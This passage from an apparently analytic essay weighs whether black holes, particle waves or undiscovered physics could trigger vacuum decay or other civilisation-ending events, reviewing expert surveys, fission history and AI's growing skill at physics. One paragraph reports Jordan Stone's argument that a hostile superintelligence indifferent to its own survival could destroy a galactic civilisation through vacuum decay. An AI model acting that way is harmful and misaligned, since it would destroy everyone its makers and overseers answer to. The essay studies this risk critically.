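The evidence now favours the view that decay near an isolated black hole remains exponentially suppressed. Even a large reduction in B would leave decay extremely unlikely. For the Higgs field in empty space, B is around 2,190 if λ is −0.012. If a black hole reduced B by the same proportion as in the model of Gazizov and colleagues, B would be about 1,155. Decay would then be some 10⁴⁵⁰ times faster, but each attempt would still have only about a 10⁻⁵⁰² chance of succeeding. If one attempt takes as long as light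 needs to travel the bubble's radius, there would be time for about 10¹⁷ attempts before a one-kilogram black hole evaporated, for a total chance of about 10⁻⁴⁸⁵.

That figure is only an illustration, because none of the five papers solves the problem for the actual Higgs field. They also leave out the bubble's effect on the black hole. The bubble's energy is equivalent to 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so it would barely change the mass of a one-kilogram black hole. But in the original claim, the decay rate depends on how much the black hole's entropy changes, and Hu and colleagues say a consistent calculation must include that change.

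Someone might try to restore equilibrium by surrounding the black hole with a thermal bath at the same temperature. This would probably not help trigger decay of the Higgs field, because the heat would raise the barrier to decay, as it does in a fireball.

### What primordial black holes could show

Small "primordial" black holes may have formed just after the Big Bang. Any that started with less than about 500 million tonnes would have evaporated by now, passing through the masses at which Gregory and Moss expect rapid vacuum decay.

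If astronomers saw a primordial black hole finish evaporating and the Earth survived, they could rule out fast vacuum decay near black holes. Either the vacuum would be stable or black holes would be poor triggers of decay. Nobody has confirmed such an event. The lack of sightings is weak evidence about whether black holes trigger decay, because primordial black holes may never have formed, and if they did trigger decay, no observers would survive to report the evaporation.

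Some physicists have assumed that small black holes trigger vacuum decay and used the vacuum's survival to limit how many primordial black holes could have existed. Rossi thinks these limits need to be reassessed.

### A survey of physicists

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They invited 105 researchers and received 20 replies. Half of the respondents were professors, and 85 per cent had published on vacuum decay.

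Respondents first estimated the probability that the vacuum is metastable. The mean was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven people answered between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven answered 10 per cent or less, and many doubted that the Standard Model holds at such high energies. The other six chose 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

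The second question asked respondents to assume that the vacuum is metastable. How likely is it that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger decay? Stone and colleagues give a mean of 18.8 per cent, which does not fit the individual answers they describe. Eleven people answered zero, five answered between 90 and 100, one answered 10 and one answered 50. This leaves two answers unaccounted for. Even if both were zero and all five high answers were exactly 90, the mean would be

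(5 × 90 + 50 + 10) ÷ 20 = 25.5 per cent.

The paper also gives a standard deviation of 42 (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Twenty answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 18.8 cannot have a standard deviation above about 40. But if the five high answers averaged 95 and the two missing ones were zero, the mean would be about 27 and the standard deviation 42. The published mean is therefore probably wrong.

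*Vacuum Decay* by Stone, Wright and Saleh, a version for online forums, repeats both the 18.8 per cent mean and the counts that do not match it. It also reports a mean of 36.3 per cent among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own answers highly, but does not give the size of this group. This figure may have the same error as the overall mean.

The 20 respondents may not represent the field. Some physicists declined because they feared the media would use the results to portray particle accelerators as dangerous, and scientists in China could not open the online form. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers, probably without realising it.

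No average describes the answers to the second question well, since 16 of the 20 were either zero or at least 90. The experts who replied disagree fundamentally about what advanced technology could do. Their answers do not measure the danger from any machine people could build soon.

### Would it have happened already?

Four of the eleven who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would have happened already. The early universe was extremely hot, and the conditions of any experiment people could attempt should have occurred naturally at some point in nearly 14 billion years.

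Like the cosmic-ray argument, this covers collisions between two particles but not a wave of a thousand or more Higgs bosons converging on one point. The heat of the early universe is also a poor test, because heat strengthens the barrier against decay. Survivor bias weakens the argument further, since we could only observe a universe that had survived.

Three others who answered zero thought that the energy needed is too high or that quantum field theory rules out triggering decay. Two objected that experiments act only locally. That objection seems mistaken, because a critical bubble is far smaller than a proton and grows on its own once formed.

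The five who answered 90 per cent or more argued that a sufficiently motivated civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Respondents suggested accelerators as wide as the Sun, accelerators that reach the Planck energy, and artificial black holes.

But a state can be physically possible without anyone being able to produce it. The laws of motion allow the molecules of a scrambled egg to return to their original places, but nobody can give each molecule the right velocity. To trigger decay, engineers would need a series of steps that leads from particles they can obtain to the right wave, and nobody has yet shown that one exists.

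### One author's estimate

The July 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25 per cent. This estimate combines three routes.

| Route | Chance that the vacuum is unstable in this way | Chance that someone could trigger it, if so | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prepared wave of Higgs bosons | 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 7 per cent |
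| A small black hole acting on the Higgs field | 70 per cent | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
| An instability in quantum gravity | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 16 per cent |

The 6 per cent in the second row is a 20 per cent chance that small black holes trigger decay, multiplied by a 30 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could make suitable ones. The essay came out before the August paper by Gazizov and colleagues, which is a reason to lower the 20 per cent. Even removing this route would reduce the total by only about three percentage points.

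Well over half of the total comes from quantum gravity, the still unknown theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics. String theory, one candidate, predicts a vast number of possible vacua that are generally metastable. The author knows of no detailed study of how anyone could trigger a decay from one to another, and calls the 20 per cent assigned to quantum gravity a guess, so the total of 25 per cent is mainly one person's opinion.

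Multiplying the survey's two means gives about 9 per cent, or about 12 per cent with the second mean corrected to 25.5. This is lower than the essay's estimate, but the multiplication is valid only if respondents' answers to the two questions were unrelated.

None of these percentages applies to the present or near future. The survey set no limit on technology, and the essay's 25 per cent is for a civilisation that can use the resources of a galaxy. The essay's author considers success very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system, but gives no number.

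### Vacuum decay as a weapon

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone, the survey's first author, argues that at the limits of technology, attackers will be able to overcome any defence, and gives vacuum decay as the main example. If so, a hostile superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) could destroy a galactic civilisation even if a friendly superintelligence protected it. The danger would be greatest if the hostile system did not care about its own survival, for instance because somebody had created it to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

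Stone gives a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is a real possibility and a 100 per cent chance that it would end a galactic civilisation of any size. A simple model in *Destroying the universe* suggests that part of a civilisation spreading across many galaxies could survive, because the expansion of the universe limits how far a vacuum decay bubble can reach. Settlements moving outwards at close to the speed of light could stay ahead of the bubble, though most of the civilisation would be lost.

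Stone also argues that even a small risk becomes almost certain disaster when hundreds of millions of independent star systems face it for long enough. This is true only if each attempt has a realistic chance of success. Suppose that a hundred million star systems each made a one-kilogram black hole every second for ten billion years, about 3 × 10²⁵ black holes in all. If each black hole had the illustrative 10⁻⁴⁸⁵ chance of triggering decay, the chance that any of them did so would still be below 10⁻⁴⁵⁹.

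Unlike today's physicists, a hostile superintelligence would want to cause the decay, and it might search for a method for a very long time. If it found one, nobody could stop the bubble after the first moments. But it would still have to build the accelerators or make the black holes, and the essay's judgement about the solar system's resources would apply to it too.

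## Whether undiscovered physics could offer a cheaper route

These limits all depend on known physics. A much better physicist, human or artificial, might discover an energy source or a trigger that nobody has imagined, which might reduce the requirements by many powers of ten. Something similar happened between 1938, when two chemists split uranium, and 1945, when a single bomb destroyed a city.

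### What the discovery of fission changed

Physicists knew about the energy in heavy atoms decades before they could release it. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat to melt its own weight of ice every hour. That same year, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that a radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as a chemical one, and perhaps a million times. But nobody could speed up radioactive decay, so nobody could release the energy quickly.

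In 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, firing charged particles at nuclei. Nearly all of the particles miss, so the beam uses more energy than the reactions release. Leo Szilard realised that a reaction set off by a neutron could keep itself going if it released more neutrons, but he did not know which element would do this.

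In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The pieces weigh less than the original by about a fifth of a proton's mass, and the difference is released as 200 million electronvolts of energy. A slow neutron carrying a fortieth of an electronvolt, eight billion times less, can trigger this release. In early 1939 teams in Paris and New York found that each fission also frees two or more neutrons, as Szilard's idea required.

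Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, nearly two million times the energy from burning a kilogram of petrol. That energy had been stored in the uranium since exploding or colliding stars made it, before the Earth formed. The discovery of fission gave people a way to trigger its release, without violating conservation of energy.

The conservation law had recently survived a more direct challenge. Electrons from some radioactive decays seemed to have too little energy, and Niels Bohr considered giving up the law to explain the shortfall. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried away the missing energy. Experimenters detected the particle in 1956.

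### What knowledge did not remove

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Plutonium, the other possible material, hardly exists in nature, so bomb makers have to produce it in a reactor. The Manhattan Project therefore spent over 90 per cent of its money on building factories and producing these materials, and less than 10 per cent on developing and making the weapons.

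The Manhattan Project spent about two billion dollars by the end of 1945. The physicist Michael Nielsen puts this at more than $20 billion in 2023 money in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and borrowed over 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind magnets, because copper was scarce. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew nearly 300 megawatts in the summer of 1945, about 1 per cent of American electricity. At that rate, they used as much energy every two and a half days as the Hiroshima bomb released.

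Electricity on this scale is no longer a barrier, since the New Carlisle data centre's computing hardware can draw more than three times as much. Energy is also not the main cost of a modern weapon. Nielsen calculates that a kilotonne's worth of electricity costs about $50,000, while an American B83 hydrogen bomb, including its development, cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 money because its energy was already in the fuel.

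Later knowledge made the industry smaller. Gas centrifuges separate uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion plants used. Thermodynamics would allow far more improvement, because the minimum work needed to extract a kilogram of uranium-235 from natural uranium is only about 60,000 joules, the energy in two millilitres of petrol. Bombs are hard to make because every known way of getting the material takes a large and conspicuous plant, not because of conservation of energy.

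### Recipes for ruin

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which physicists of the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with cheap, ordinary materials. Governments could not control the materials, and among billions of people a few would want to use them. Bostrom concluded that humanity was lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

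The thought experiment illustrates what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

Nielsen asks whether our world contains "recipes for ruin", meaning procedures that are simple, easy to carry out and immensely destructive. He regards the question as open and thinks the evidence does not justify confidence that none exist. An expert's disbelief is weak evidence against them. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

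To show how such a recipe could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. A thin coating of magnesium oxide protects each grain, and carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have rarely seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet.

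The Earth has a milder example. In 1923 the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall pointed out that nitrogen, oxygen and water are less stable together than the dilute nitric acid they could form. They hoped that no catalyst for this reaction would ever arise in nature, because the reaction would turn the oceans to acid. Without a catalyst, nitrogen molecules hold together too tightly to react. A catalyst works only where it is present, so even if somebody found one, they would have to make and spread it on an industrial scale to treat the oceans.

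Nielsen accepts the common argument that an easy recipe for catastrophe would already have occurred by accident, but only for things that happen often in nature. The number of ways to arrange a group of molecules grows exponentially with its size, so only a negligible share of these arrangements has arisen by chance in four billion years, while someone who understands the chemistry can find the dangerous ones without trying the rest. The cosmic-ray argument has the same weakness when the danger comes from an engineered arrangement.

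David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford University, argues more generally in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable given the right knowledge. He reasons that if a transformation remained impossible however much people knew, that regularity would itself be a law of nature forbidding it. Some physicists in the vacuum decay survey reasoned in a similar way.

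If Deutsch is right, the lack of a known method is never a permanent protection. But he also holds that creating knowledge takes matter, energy and evidence, and his claim sets no limit on how much matter and energy it would take to use that knowledge. The laws of physics permit dismantling Mercury, for example, but doing so would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. An AI system could cause a catastrophe with little matter and energy only if the laws permit such a method, and general arguments about knowledge cannot establish that they do.

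### Why a useful new particle should already have appeared

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that people already know all the laws behind everyday phenomena, including chemistry, biology and technology. He means the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with Einstein's theory of gravity. It is an effective field theory, meaning it is accurate only up to some maximum energy and needs larger corrections closer to that limit.

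Carroll puts the tested range at about 100 GeV per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts and nuclear reactions about ten million, so both are far inside it. A particle too heavy for experiments to have produced can still affect them slightly. Its typical effect, compared with that of a light particle that interacts equally strongly, is about

(energy of the process ÷ energy equivalent of the new particle's mass)².

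For a particle of 100 GeV, this comes to about 10⁻²⁰ for a chemical process at ten electronvolts and 10⁻⁸ for a nuclear one. Such a small effect matters only if it permits something that would otherwise never happen, such as proton decay.

Suppose an unknown low-mass particle X bounces off electrons strongly enough to affect ordinary matter. Quantum field theory describes the bounce with a function of the particles' energies and momenta. By a principle called crossing symmetry, the same function, evaluated at different energies and momenta, also gives the probability that an electron and a positron turn into an X and its antiparticle. An interaction strong enough to affect ordinary matter therefore also makes X easy to produce.

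CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), the LHC's predecessor, ran from 1989 to 2000 and reached 209 GeV. If light X particles had escaped its detectors, the measured energy would have fallen short of the collision energy. LEP produced some 17 million Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, and the share that decayed invisibly matched the share expected from the three known types of neutrino to within about 1 per cent.

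Any light particle still undiscovered must therefore interact very weakly with ordinary matter, so it would have little effect. Neutrinos also interact very weakly, and about 65 billion of them from the Sun pass through every square centimetre of the Earth each second without a noticeable effect.

A very weak force could still matter if it acted over long distances, because the pulls of many atoms would add up, as they do in gravity. Physicists look for such forces by hanging weights from thin fibres and measuring how slightly the fibres twist. They have excluded any new force as strong as gravity with a range of more than about a twentieth of a millimetre. The limits are looser at shorter range, but even a force a million times stronger than gravity would be about 10³⁰ times weaker than the electric force between two protons.

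Carroll therefore expects no new technology from undiscovered particles. Those that interact strongly either are so heavy that making them takes too much energy or decay too soon to use. The light, stable ones interact so weakly that they pass through any machine.

#### How secure the argument is

Carroll's argument relies on crossing symmetry, which has not been proved in general. Mizera (2021), in *Bounds on Crossing Symmetry*, notes that it does not follow directly from any physical principle and that nobody has proved it for massless particles such as photons. Deriving it from basic principles was still an open problem in 2025 (*Crossing symmetry including non planar diagrams in perturbative QFT*). However, Carroll needs only the simplest case, in which two particles go in and two come out. Mathematical physicists proved a version of this in the 1960s for theories without massless particles,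 and physicists routinely use crossing symmetry in calculations that agree with experiment.

The argument also assumes that quantum field theory holds throughout the tested range. The particle physics survey *Perspectives and Questions* (2025) lists the limits of local quantum field theory as an open question. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), Don Page objects that there is virtually no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. A similar doubt applies to any complicated system, because experiments usually test only a few particles at a time. But chemists and engineers have built a wide variety of complicated systems without needing a new force to explain any of them.

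### What the argument leaves open

Carroll's argument would not have ruled out fission if he had made it in 1938. Physicists already knew about the protons, neutrons and electrons that make up uranium. They then discovered that one arrangement of these particles could trigger a change in another. The oversight behind Castle Bravo was of the same kind. Carroll's argument limits the components someone could use to cause a catastrophe, but it does little to rule out unknown ways of combining them.

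Physicists have measured the masses of ordinary nuclei, so the energy available from rearranging them is well known. Turning air or rock entirely into iron would release only about a thousandth of its mass as energy. Undiscovered physics might offer a new way to trigger this release, but getting more energy from these nuclei would require turning them into strange matter or destroying their protons and neutrons.

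In 1956 a team at Berkeley led by Luis Alvarez found hydrogen nuclei fusing in a tank of liquid hydrogen, hundreds of degrees below freezing. A muon had replaced an electron and, because it is 207 times heavier, pulled two nuclei close enough to fuse without heat. The team briefly thought they had solved the world's energy problems.

Muon-catalyzed fusion releases less energy than it takes to make the muons, so it can't spread. A muon lives for about two millionths of a second and often sticks to the helium it helps to create. Under the best conditions later experiments achieved, each muon causes about 150 fusions between deuterium and tritium, which release 2.6 GeV, while making the muon takes about 5 GeV. The process still shows that fusion does not always require the temperatures that ruled out a burning atmosphere.

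Very heavy particles left over from the early universe are another gap. Some theories predict magnetic monopoles, isolated magnetic poles about 10¹⁶ times as heavy as a proton, which no collider could make. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that such a monopole could make protons decay without being used up. A kilogram of any material could then release more than a hundred times the energy that a kilogram of hydrogen releases by fusing into helium. Searches have found no monopoles. Neutron stars would capture them and heat up, so the fact that old neutron stars are cool implies that monopoles of this kind are extremely rare.

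Dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together, certainly exists, but it is too thinly spread to be a convenient source of energy. At the density astronomers infer near the Sun, the Earth's volume contains less than a kilogram of it, and about 20 grams pass through the planet each second. Converting all of that passing mass into energy would produce about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times the world's energy supply but less than 2 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This would require a machine as wide as the planet that could catch particles that no experiment has been confirmed to detect.

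Dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, is even less dense. The Earth's volume contains about 6 × 10¹¹ joules of it, roughly the energy released by burning 18,000 litres of petrol. Empty space could release far more only through vacuum decay.

If undiscovered physics offers a route that needs less energy and matter, it would lie above 100 GeV, where the Core Theory may fail, or in the unknown theory of quantum gravity. New physics there could change the stability of the vacuum or make tiny black holes easier to form. Nobody can rule out by argument alone a trigger at these energies that needs little energy or matter overall, although cosmic rays have already produced ordinary two-particle collisions well beyond the LHC's reach without any known catastrophe.

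### How much physics an AI system could find by thinking

The history of fission gives some support to the idea that new physics can be discovered by thought. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. The known masses already implied that splitting uranium would release energy. A better physicist could have found fission in the existing data four years early. But a chain reaction depends on how many neutrons each fission frees, and no theory of the time could predict that number, so someone had to measure it.

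Simulation cannot replace all such measurements, even when the laws are known. The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in a material, but solving it directly quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Storing their quantum state on a grid with only ten points in each direction for each electron would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

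Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones take more computation. In one popular method, the computation grows as the cube of the number of electrons. In a more accurate method, it grows as the fourth power, so a computer that needs 100 minutes to treat 100 electrons would need about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. Even the more accurate method has been wrong by 11 per cent about the band gap of zinc oxide, a basic property of any semiconductor. Better algorithms, machine learning and quantum computers may improve on this, though nobody knows by how much. A real sample also contains impurities and defects that no calculation can reveal, so somebody has to examine it.

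AI systems are nevertheless becoming very good at physics that needs no laboratory. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected unpublished problems that take leading experts about a day each. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), the final score was 49 out of 50, and the model also found hidden errors in several of the physicists' answers. According to the same article, AI has not yet made a major discovery that physicists recognise, and proposed theories of quantum gravity are hard to test by experiment or computer.

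The most celebrated result so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory that describes every force except gravity. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* an AI proof that the quantum version exists, meaning that the exact theory can satisfy a consistent set of axioms. 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* that nobody had shown this before, although physicists had long used the theory through well-tested approximations and simulations.

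A committee led by the Nobel laureate David Gross examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. A computer can check that each step is valid, but people still have to judge whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that OpenAI's first version of the theorem was slightly too weak, wrote stronger tests, and confirmed that the proof passed them. They also found that the proof lacked proper credit for the earlier work it relies on.

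The proof confirms that equations physicists already trusted make sense. It does not predict a new particle or measure a cross section, and it cannot show that nature obeys the equations at untested energies.

People could easily mistake an AI's mathematical discovery about fluids for a discovery in physics. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* describes a proof by OpenAI's agents that a smoothly moving fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in a finite time, at which point the Navier–Stokes equations no longer have a smooth solution. This offers no new source of energy, because in the equations the fluid's total energy cannot exceed what it started with plus what the force supplies. Real water also consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it before any singularity forms.

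Calculation could matter more where physicists know the laws but have not worked out their consequences. Strange matter is the clearest case in physics. An AI system that learned to solve the equations for quarks in cold, dense matter could determine whether strange matter is stable and what charge it carries, without discovering a new particle or law. The Yang–Mills proof does not provide a method for solving those equations.
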